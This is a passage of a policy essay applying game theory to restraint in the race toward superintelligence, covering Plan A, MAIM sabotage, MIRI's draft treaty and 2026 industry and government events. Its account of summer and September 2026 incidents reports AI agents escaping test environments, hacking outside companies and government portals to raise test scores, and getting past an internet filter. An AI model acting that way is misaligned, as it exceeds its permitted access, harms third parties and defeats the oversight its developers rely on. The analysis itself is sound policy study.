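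Faster detection never hurts in this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, because the firms have no doubts about each other's rationality and can start racing again if a rival cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stopped could never resume, so it had more reason to wait for proof. Real developers can resume but also distrust each other, and neither paper covers that combination.

The version with a lag also leaves out the most worrying use of a hidden model, because internal models in it do nothing until their release. A developer near the self-improvement threshold would immediately put them to work on AI research. It could then gain much more during the lag than at an ordinary speed, and it could lose control of a model its rivals had never seen. The lags in the table are probably too long for that situation.

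### Adding a final victory

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the game ends only when a disaster leaves both firms with nothing. A firm can get ahead and earn more, but it can never put its rival out of the race for good. The models therefore leave out a permanent win, the event that made restraint so fragile in the example with a winner's prize. One could add such a win to the models and see what changes.

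Return to the last firm still racing in *Racing to Ruin*, which stops when the yearly hazard reaches $\alpha$. Suppose that while it continues, it also has a chance $v$ per year of winning for good, and that victory would make its future worth $M$ times as much. It now stops only when

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\alpha+v(M-1).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a 10% yearly chance of victory and a prize worth ten times the firm's present future, the firm continues until the hazard reaches 1.4 instead of 0.5. If the hazard starts at 0.1 and doubles every year, the firm stops after 3.8 years instead of 2.3.

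If the chance of victory rises together with the hazard, the firm may never stop. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to expect this, since the sudden jump in capability that would make an advantage decisive is also the kind most likely to escape control. If winning were worth ten times what the firm's future is worth now, the firm would continue forever as long as victory was at least one ninth as likely as disaster. The proof that both firms stop would then fail at its first step, so a firm that stopped could no longer expect its rival to follow and would risk the rival winning.

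Pacing along the safety threshold is just as vulnerable. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.3448. Suppose a mutual race also carries a chance per unit of time that one firm wins permanently, with each firm equally likely to win. The winner gets ten times the value of pacing and the loser gets nothing. Racing is then worth more than pacing once that chance exceeds 0.1, even though disaster is still nine times as likely as victory at that point. If a secret head start ensured that any winner would be the cheating firm, a chance of about 0.04 would be enough to make racing worth more.

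A government that regards extinction as far worse than defeat would be less willing to make this trade. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can lose only their profits, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model, countries can assign any cost to a disaster. Even with a prize for the winner, two evenly matched countries in the latter model can hold back if that cost is at least 1.6 times the prize. But the countries choose only once, so we can't infer from this result how they would behave in the years before that choice, when each might still gain by moving first.

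## Proposals to give rivals a future worth protecting, 2025 to 2026

A developer with a good chance of winning outright may cross the self-improvement threshold even if it fears a disaster. From 2025 on, several groups proposed agreements and threats that might still restrain rivals by changing what a developer could gain or lose in the years before the threshold. Some would reduce the value of winning or make a secret attempt easier to stop. A halt with no end date would remove the known last round, so rivals could not reason backward from it to abandoning restraint earlier. Older ideas from economics about splitting up large steps and linking separate agreements are also relevant.

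The example with a winner's prize offers a rough test. Lasting restraint was worth 30 points to each player, outright victory was worth 40, and permanent mutual defection was worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. Player A would gain from secretly taking a step toward victory only if the step had more than a 59% chance of success.

### A smaller prize

If victory is worth less than about 27.8 points, A does better with restraint even when cheating would guarantee victory. At 27.8 points, cheating gives A 5 points now and 0.9 × 27.8 ≈ 25 later, which equals the 30 from restraint. Shortening the winner's lead is one way to reduce the value of victory. The table extends the earlier case, in which the winner gets 4 points a round until its rival catches up.

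| How long the lead lasts | Value of winning | Chance of success above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| For good | 40 | 59% |
| 20 rounds | 36.4 | 67% |
| 10 rounds | 29.5 | 91% |
| 8 rounds | 27.1 | cheating never pays |

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would keep many developers close to the frontier. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries. The plan is written as a year-by-year story about a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the two governments first track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into licensed data centers, where each side can inspect the other's work. They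 then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Existing companies still train the models, but everyone in the world can use them. All research is public, so no company can build a lead on a secret discovery.

The deal could also make restraint worth more. The AI Futures Project expects AI below superintelligence to produce economic growth of more than 100% a year. In the example, if restraint earned 4.1 points a round instead of 3, it would be worth as much as even a certain victory worth 40. But winning would probably be worth more in a richer world too. The plan also gives other countries a share of the new wealth. If a winner had to give up 31% of its gains, winning would be worth only 27.6, but a winner that nobody could resist would have no reason to share them.

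Even if developers are kept level before the threshold, one that crosses it alone could still gain a long lead. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay largely sympathetic to the plan, argues that the deal could make such a lead much more dangerous. Under the deal, software progress pauses around 2030, but the world's computing power keeps growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast as in 2030, and progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

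More developers would also have the means to try to gain a lead quickly and in secret. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%, compared with about 10% for two developers. Plan A makes it harder to build a lead slowly and openly, but a fast, secret attempt might be more rewarding than before.

The leader may not want a smaller prize, either. If the two countries are evenly matched, an open race is worth 20 points to each, and both prefer restraint. If the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, a race is worth 32 points to it and 8 to China, so only China prefers restraint. The leader prefers restraint only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 75% or fears losing control of what it builds. In the AI Futures Project's story, that fear persuades the American president.

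China may not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, points out that China trails by perhaps eight months in AI models but leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A confident rising power may not think it needs such an intrusive agreement to survive. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that China would indeed have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but that the United States would then have more. The example supports this reply if both governments see the race the same way, but neither will sign if each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning.

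### A step that rivals can stop

A developer also has less reason to cheat if its rivals can stop it in time. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They expected great powers to sabotage threatening projects rather than let a rival build a superintelligence, starting with covert interference and escalating through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and wanted governments to stabilize it with clear warnings and inspections.

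Suppose A would certainly win by taking the step if nobody interfered, but sabotage blocks half of all attempts. A's chance of winning is then 50%, below the 59% it needs, and cheating is worth 27.5 points instead of 30. Blocking 41% of attempts would be just enough. If winning were worth 100 points, sabotage would have to block about 80% of them.

These figures assume that a blocked attempt ends cooperation for good. If both sides went back to restraint afterward, A would get 5 points now and at least 0.9 × 30 = 27 later, so it would gain by trying even if it had no chance of winning. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND similarly objected that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not give it a reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that even a determined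 country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would reveal its hostile intentions by doing so. Revealing those intentions matters more in the example, because a country can't expect its rivals to return to restraint after they have seen it bid for dominance.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt superintelligence development, notes that developers monitor their training runs closely and can restart from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other, but neither stopped the other's progress.

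Delay can still deter cheating if it is long enough. Suppose both players defect while A repairs the damage, and A then wins anyway. With a three-round delay, cheating is worth 33.7 points, which is still more than restraint, but with a five-round delay it is worth 29.9, which is less. If B used the time to catch up, a shorter delay would be enough.

Rivals must also know when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists a clear red line as one of the things that make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and his co-authors had proposed drawing the line for AI at a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no time to respond, and that developers will approach the line gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. It also considers the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage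 is supposed to make countries accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that seeing a rival's progress is a bigger problem than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledged.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most forecasts put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argued that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Governments could begin with ordinary spying and agree on better verification later. That is a plausible path to an agreement, but the cyberattack comparison is weak because everyone would notice if a country's power grid went down, while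 automated research might look much like ordinary work at an AI company.

Plan A tries to avoid these problems by building the means of sabotage into the agreement. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them coded messages. China's data centers go to Canada on the same terms. If either side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's computing power and expects to lose its own in return. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

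Forethought doubts that China, if it were the victim, would destroy American data centers, because the United States would then destroy China's. The same fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from launching their missiles. An exchange of attacks on data centers would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. Under the plan, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. After the exchange, both would have only the chips they had kept in storage, and China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

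Benoît and Krishna found this weakness in punishments that hurt both players, since both would rather call them off. Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then ruin both countries.

The critique of the plan also argues that radar can show missiles are in the air, but the evidence that someone has started an intelligence explosion might be a disputed judgment by experts. A government might also use the switch for some other purpose, such as crippling a rival that depended more on AI than it did. The plan offers no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and the critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping argue over a new training method until Xi gives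 in.

The author who replied said that his team had debated how much structure to specify. He thought that openness combined with the threat of destruction would be better than no agreement, and he invited better proposals. He may be right, but governments would still have to be willing to sign. The lack of smaller penalties is also a serious gap in a repeated game. Nobody would believe that a country would destroy most of two economies over an unauthorized training run, so each side could commit many small violations without fear.

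The critic objected that monitoring on this scale would give governments physical access to nearly all AI activity, and that the plan bans further advanced models that people could download and run privately. The plan's author answered that the plan would still work without that ban and with much more private use.

### Many small steps instead of a decisive one

Rivals can also reduce the temptation to cheat by never putting much at risk at once. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they divide the money into many small payments and take turns, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one payment.

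Suppose two developers agree to open all their data centers to each other's inspectors. Each loses 200 points by being inspected and gains 400 by inspecting the other. If they open everything at once, each gains 200 overall when both comply, but either could gain another 200 by cheating. If they instead proceed in ten equal stages, cheating in one stage gains a developer only 20 points and forfeits 20 in every later stage. But no stage follows the tenth, so neither developer complies in it. That removes the reason to comply in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

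The developers can avoid a known last stage by making each stage smaller than the one before and never quite finishing. For example, the first stage might cover 40% of the data centers, with each later stage 60% as large as the one before it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later stages are always worth about 1.17 times what a developer could save by cheating now, so both continue. After ten stages, only 0.6% remains uninspected. But if each stage were less than about 56% as large as the previous one, too little would remain to deter cheating. Real data centers also can't be divided forever, so somebody eventually has to open the last one on trust.

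Plan A and MIRI's proposed halt both contain versions of this idea. Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise the ceiling on AI capability a little at a time. MIRI would start with openness and confidence-building before asking anyone to stop. In Powell's model, states could stay at peace if power shifted gradually, and a series of small agreed steps would likewise keep any single step from deciding the contest.

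The self-improvement threshold may not divide neatly into small steps. An agreement can also combine small steps into a large one by postponing them, so a single violation can gain more the longer the deal lasts. Under Plan A, researchers publish their new algorithms but may not use the dangerous ones. Forethought points out that a violator could use all the banned algorithms at once, on a much larger stock of chips.

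Forethought therefore leans toward the opposite arrangement, at least initially. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories and let software improve slowly, so that no large reserve built up. One drawback is that software progress may lead to systems that think in ways people cannot follow, whereas more computing power can make AI more capable while keeping its reasoning readable. Another is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought is not sure which approach is safer, but notes that governments could add chips later if they changed their minds, while few would agree to destroy factories they had built.

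Small steps can also help a side that cheats, since each violation may look too minor to punish. An agreed schedule partly solves this. If both sides are due to take the same step on the same day, it is easier to notice when only one does, and that side can respond by withholding its next step.

### Stakes outside AI

Rivals usually have other dealings with each other. The United States and China trade heavily, and a country that broke an AI agreement might lose some of that trade or see other treaties collapse. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston worked out when similar links between firms that compete in several markets help them sustain collusion.

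If rivals will punish a firm in every market for cheating in one, a firm that cheats will cheat in all of them at once. When the markets are identical and the firms are equally strong in each, the gain from cheating grows as fast as the punishment, so linking the markets makes no difference. Linking them helps when the threat of punishment in one market is more than enough to sustain cooperation there, because the firms can use the excess to support cooperation in another.

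Suppose two countries play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over trade, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. A country that cheats gains 2 points but loses future cooperation worth 18. In a second game, over AI, a lone defector gets 30 instead of 5, so cheating gains 27 and still loses 18, and the AI agreement would fail on its own. If the countries link the two agreements, cheating on both gains 29 and loses 36, so both hold. If both games had the AI game's payoffs, linking them would not help, because cheating would gain 54 and lose 36.

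The strongest objection to linkage is that a country with a permanent advantage might lose nothing, because it could demand to keep its trade or no longer need it. The table extends the earlier example with the winner's prize by adding other agreements that give each country extra points in every round. It shows the chance of winning above which a country does better by cheating.

| Value of other agreements per round | A cheat loses them even if it wins | A cheat loses them only if it fails |
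|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 65% |
| 1 | 93% | 69% |
| 3 | no chance is high enough | 80% |

If winning would free a developer from sanctions, no amount of trade can deter one that is certain to win. But no developer could be certain, and linking trade to compliance raises the chance of success a developer would need for cheating to be worthwhile. Other countries could strengthen this deterrent by imposing sanctions at the first signs of cheating, while sanctions would still hurt the cheater.

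Linked agreements can also fall together. If a lone defector in the AI game got 50 points instead of 30, cheating on both agreements would gain 49 and lose 36, so a link would endanger trade that was safe by itself. In Bernheim and Whinston's theory, firms can keep the markets separate when linking them would not help. That works only if they foresee the larger temptation. Governments that tied trade to AI restraint years before the threshold might have to separate the two as the gain from defecting grew, and a rival would probably take that as a sign that restraint was about to end.

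### A halt with no fixed end

MIRI's researchers doubted that threats could make the last stretch before superintelligence safe, so they proposed stopping well short of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than about 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Groups of more than 16 high-end chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities; 16 such chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI models.

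The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ calculations to train in 2025 would take about 4 × 10²¹ in 2030, and a training run that small would be beyond what inspectors could monitor. They think research bans would be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Countries outside the agreement could face sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage.

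The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, with no date attached. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- AI safety researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.
- Experts broadly agree that the same methods would work for superintelligence.
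- Strong safeguards exist against misuse and against dangerous AI spreading.
- A cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to take over development.

Nobody knows when the conditions for ending the halt will be met, so rivals have no agreed last round from which to reason backward. Suppose each year ends with a 20% chance that the halt gives way to an open race, whatever anyone has done. The halt then lasts five years on average, and restraint can hold throughout, because 20% is well below the 44% limit in the earlier example. If everyone knew the halt would last exactly five years, restraint would unravel.

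One objection is that a few years would be enough, because AI systems could do the safety research quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if a very careful developer tried it, but they would not gamble on it, because early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem or might not be trying to. Another objection is that the draft leaves existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke the treaty could build a superintelligence fairly soon. Dismantling the chip industry would make that take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept, relying on inspections and political will to address the remaining risk.

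The AI Futures Project's planners worry instead that an open-ended halt will fall apart before anyone has used the time it provides. Astral Codex Ten mentions the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted decades but broke down in the 2020s, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Under Plan A, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. But chips keep getting better and cheaper, so a few hidden computers may one day be enough. The planners therefore want to finish within a decade or two.

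A 5% chance of collapse each year would not by itself undermine restraint, but it would give the treaty only a 36% chance of lasting twenty years. MIRI's halt might need to last that long or longer, and it would have to survive changes of government that bring in leaders who may not remember why their countries signed it.

### How to start again

A pause with a known end date gives each developer a reason to start before it ends. In the earlier example, cheating in the last round before an open race was worth 23 points and holding back was worth 21, so restraint unraveled in that round and then in the rounds before it.

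Developers can also prepare for the end of a pause without breaking any rules, by buying chips and hiring researchers. Computing power grows about fivefold each year in the early part of Plan A. If it grew that fast during a two-year pause in software progress, developers would restart with about 25 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would then run about nine times as fast as it would have before the pause.

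MIRI and the AI Futures Project would both end restraint when certain conditions are met, although the AI Futures Project's plan has a year in its title. The project suggests 2040 as the year when people might trust AI enough to give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. In Astral Codex Ten's reading of the plan, the step to superintelligence could then wait until 2100 if AI systems that people had good reason to trust advised the delay.

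Conditions help only while it is hard to predict when they will be met. If three of MIRI's four conditions were met and a meeting in June was likely to confirm the fourth, June would become the end date. Even without a fixed date, restraint would unravel if both sides could foresee when the chance of a race would pass the 44% limit for good. Progress on safety would also reduce the fear of disaster, so restraint could weaken for both reasons at once.

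Someone also has to decide whether the conditions are met. Under MIRI's draft, an executive council would govern the agreement, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. The country that expected to win a race would want to declare AI safe, while the other would want more research. If both had to agree, the weaker side could prolong the halt indefinitely, and the stronger side might decide to leave. The critic of Plan A raised the same difficulty with that plan. Each country would probably reject a tie-breaking rule that suited the other, and neither would want to give anyone else the deciding vote.

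A pause is easier to end if it leads to something better than an open race. MIRI's condition that an international project be ready to take over serves this purpose, as does Plan A's ceiling, which the United States and China would raise together. Suppose the countries move on to joint development if both have held back, and race if either has cheated. Cheating in the last round of the pause is still worth 23 points. Restraint is worth 3 plus 0.9 times the value of joint development, so it is the better choice if joint development is worth at least 22.2 points, slightly more than the 20 an open race is worth. A known end date would then do little harm. But joint development would also have to be stable, and a partner who could win 40 points alone by leaving would still be tempted to leave.

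## Restraint under test, January to December 2026

Plan A and MIRI's halt are proposed agreements between governments. In 2026, companies and governments took the more modest steps of issuing warnings, pausing some training and promising to let outsiders monitor their work. Judging whether restraint began to unravel that year requires knowing what unraveling would look like.

### How to recognize unraveling

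Restraint has unraveled if a developer held back on condition that its rivals did too, then stopped holding back because the self-improvement threshold seemed near. This excludes a company that never slowed down. It also excludes one that pauses to repair its own security and resumes once the repair is finished, because neither decision is a response to its rivals. A company that breaks a promise because a competitor is catching up is excluded too, because it has the ordinary motive of a player in a single prisoner's dilemma, whether or not a last round is coming.

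Complete unraveling would be hard to see, though. In the ten-round game, rational players defect from round 1, so an observer never sees cooperation collapse. A year without mutual restraint could mean that developers had reasoned back from the threshold and given up in advance, or only that they had never managed to agree. Their stated reasons may help distinguish the two. A developer that calls restraint pointless because somebody will soon win for good is making the last-round argument, while one that blames what its rivals are doing today is describing an ordinary dilemma. Companies choose their public reasons carefully, so this evidence is weak, but little other evidence is available.

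### A forecast in January and a withdrawn promise in February

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed the arrival of AGI. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei still thought that AI could match Nobel laureates in several fields by 2026 or 2027, because systems that write code and do research would speed up their own improvement. Hassabis saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade and expected the natural sciences to be harder for AI than coding and mathematics.

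In a World Economic Forum podcast, Amodei spoke of "immense and grave risks" alongside cures for cancer and tropical diseases. But when he asked himself aloud why he could not slow down to Hassabis's timeline, he answered that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace," as The AI Daily Brief, another podcast, quotes him. He was complaining about what rivals are doing now. He did not argue that a coming last round made restraint useless, and he was not giving up any restraint.

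The gap between the two forecasts matters more for the theory. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, restraint could survive as long as the chance of an open race starting by accident stayed below 44% a round. Hassabis's estimate, spread evenly over five years, comes to about 13% a year. If AGI would start such a race and each year is one round, someone who shared his view could still hold back, but someone who saw a 50% chance of AGI within the year could not. Rivals whose estimates differ by several years also have no agreed last round to reason backward from.

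The event that most resembles unraveling came on February 24, when a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the company's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The policy is a set of voluntary rules about the safeguards Anthropic should have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

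Anthropic did give up a commitment to restraint because of competition. But the commitment concerned a possible future pause, and the company had made it without requiring rivals to do the same. The new condition also concerns Anthropic's current position in the race, which would matter even if the race had no end. The change therefore only partly meets the standard for unraveling.

It better fits the prediction of the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, in which a large lead makes a frontrunner more willing to pause. Anthropic's new rule follows the same logic, but it would produce very little restraint if every company adopted it, because at most one company can have a significant lead, and in a close race none does. The lead a company needs would also grow as the threshold approached, since a rival with faster research could make up more ground during a pause of the same length.

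### Calls to slow down together

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

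The legislation that Anthropic proposed that month was milder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued for regulating the most advanced models like aircraft. Independent testers would examine them for dangers involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed. He thought stricter rules might be necessary "perhaps relatively soon," if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, but he did not want lawmakers to act before the evidence justified it.

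Such a law would protect the public more than it would restrain a race. If the government could only block releases, a company whose model failed the test would lose the commercial benefits of releasing it, but could still approach the self-improvement threshold by using it in its own research to build the next model. Testing for automated research would at least reveal that this was possible.

In July, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace frontier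 AI development. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later but did not promise to slow down, even if others did. A signature is also weak evidence of willingness, because a developer that intended to race might sign in the hope that its rivals would pause. A public statement can do more in a stag hunt, where the rivals lack only trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this kind of reason for signing, saying that the statement would help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms."

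Restraint becomes easier if it is common knowledge that everyone wants it, but harder if it is common knowledge when it will end. The statement drew more public attention to a shared wish for pacing and a shared belief that automated research might be close. But it contained no date, so it gave rivals much more reason to hope for restraint than to reason backward from when it would end.

### Pauses after security failures

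Some developers slowed down that summer after their own systems caused harm. OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

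OpenAI's pause was short and covered only part of its work. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week stop to the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behavior) that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

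OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government portal, and other developers had reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

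These pauses were restraint in the everyday sense, and they slowed the companies down. But OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had better safeguards, whatever its rivals did. A company with no competitors would have had the same reason to stop. A company that resumes training once its safeguards are in place has completed its pause rather than defected. The pauses are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which a firm stops because continuing has become too dangerous, than to cooperation that depends on the threat of retaliation.

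They do count against the claim that competition prevents any company from ever stopping. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. She observed that this undercut the industry's usual argument that it could not escape the race.

How much of its lead a company loses by pausing, however, depends on how fast its rivals are moving. At today's pace, a two-week pause uses up only a sixteenth of an eight-month lead. If AI had made the rivals' research ten times as fast, they would make 20 weeks of ordinary progress in those two weeks, erasing more than half of the lead. A company that readily pauses now might therefore refuse to pause near the threshold, even if it were just as careful as before.

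### Evaluators and a speed limit

Amodei published a broader plan on September 12 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same continuous access that employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

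One company had taken a step and its main competitor had promised to match it, which is how tit-for-tat begins. But the step concerned observation, and neither company promised to develop AI more slowly. Observation would still matter if a real limit later existed, because deterring a secret attempt requires a much higher chance of discovery as the threshold gets closer. Evaluators inside a company could notice a hidden model long before its release. Their findings would help restrain rivals only if the rivals could learn of them, and a company might accept safety inspectors more readily than inspectors who reported its progress to competitors.

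Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. He thought some agreements with authoritarian governments would be harder to reach than others. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Requiring tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be hardest. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage."

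If AI could make research ten times as fast as people can do it alone, one developer's two-month lead over another would equal 20 months of ordinary progress at full speed. The table shows what the lead would equal if research were limited to lower speeds, and what a developer could gain by secretly working at full speed for two months while its rival complied.

| Speed limit, compared with research by people alone | What a two-month lead is worth | Gain from breaking the limit for two months |
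|---|---|---|
| 10 times (no real limit) | 20 months | none |
| 5 times | 10 months | 10 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 14 months |
| 1 time | 2 months | 18 months |

A lower limit makes an honest lead less threatening but gives a secret violator a larger advantage. Amodei's choice of a moderate limit therefore makes sense, because it reduces the danger without giving cheats the largest possible advantage. The leader would still be two months ahead, but that lead would be worth less, and a government counting on it for protection might not consider the loss small.

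Amodei compared the limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country able to deter an attack. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer that respects a speed limit has no equivalent of those remaining missiles to protect it from a rival that breaks the limit. It would have to discover the violation before the rival got too far ahead.

Even a moderate limit faced several obstacles. ABC News cited competition with China, opposition from President Trump and the record sums that Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to raise through public share sales, although OpenAI had postponed its sale while it worked on safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down. Roytburg reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was the greater danger.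 She noted that only a few rich companies could easily afford the testing and verification that Amodei and Altman were proposing. Smaller developers therefore have a reason to stay out of such an arrangement, and any that do could become rivals who have made no promise to hold back.

### A voluntary accord

The American government preferred voluntary rules. In early August, it and the leading companies agreed on a framework that let officials review advanced models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a broader accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police."

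On December 3 officials met the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. According to CNA (2026), by December 31 each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it would keep those models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The companies would also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

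The accord deals with the kind of failure that led to the summer's pauses. It doesn't limit speed, so a company could meet all these deadlines while developing AI as fast as it could. The deadlines also mark when certain duties begin, so they don't create a last round. The auditors might eventually provide the monitoring that a limit on speed would need, but each company would hire its own auditor, and rivals have little reason to trust one paid by their competitor.

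### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held talks on AI in September, shortly before the companies signed the accord. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg reported that China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed the subject in Geneva in May 2024.

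A few days later, after Trump had received Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, while the Chinese State Council called it AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report.

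Bessent described the aims in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him directly as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* paraphrases him as adding that neither side should have illusions about their differences. VOA (2026) reported that in mid-November the channel was still not working and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

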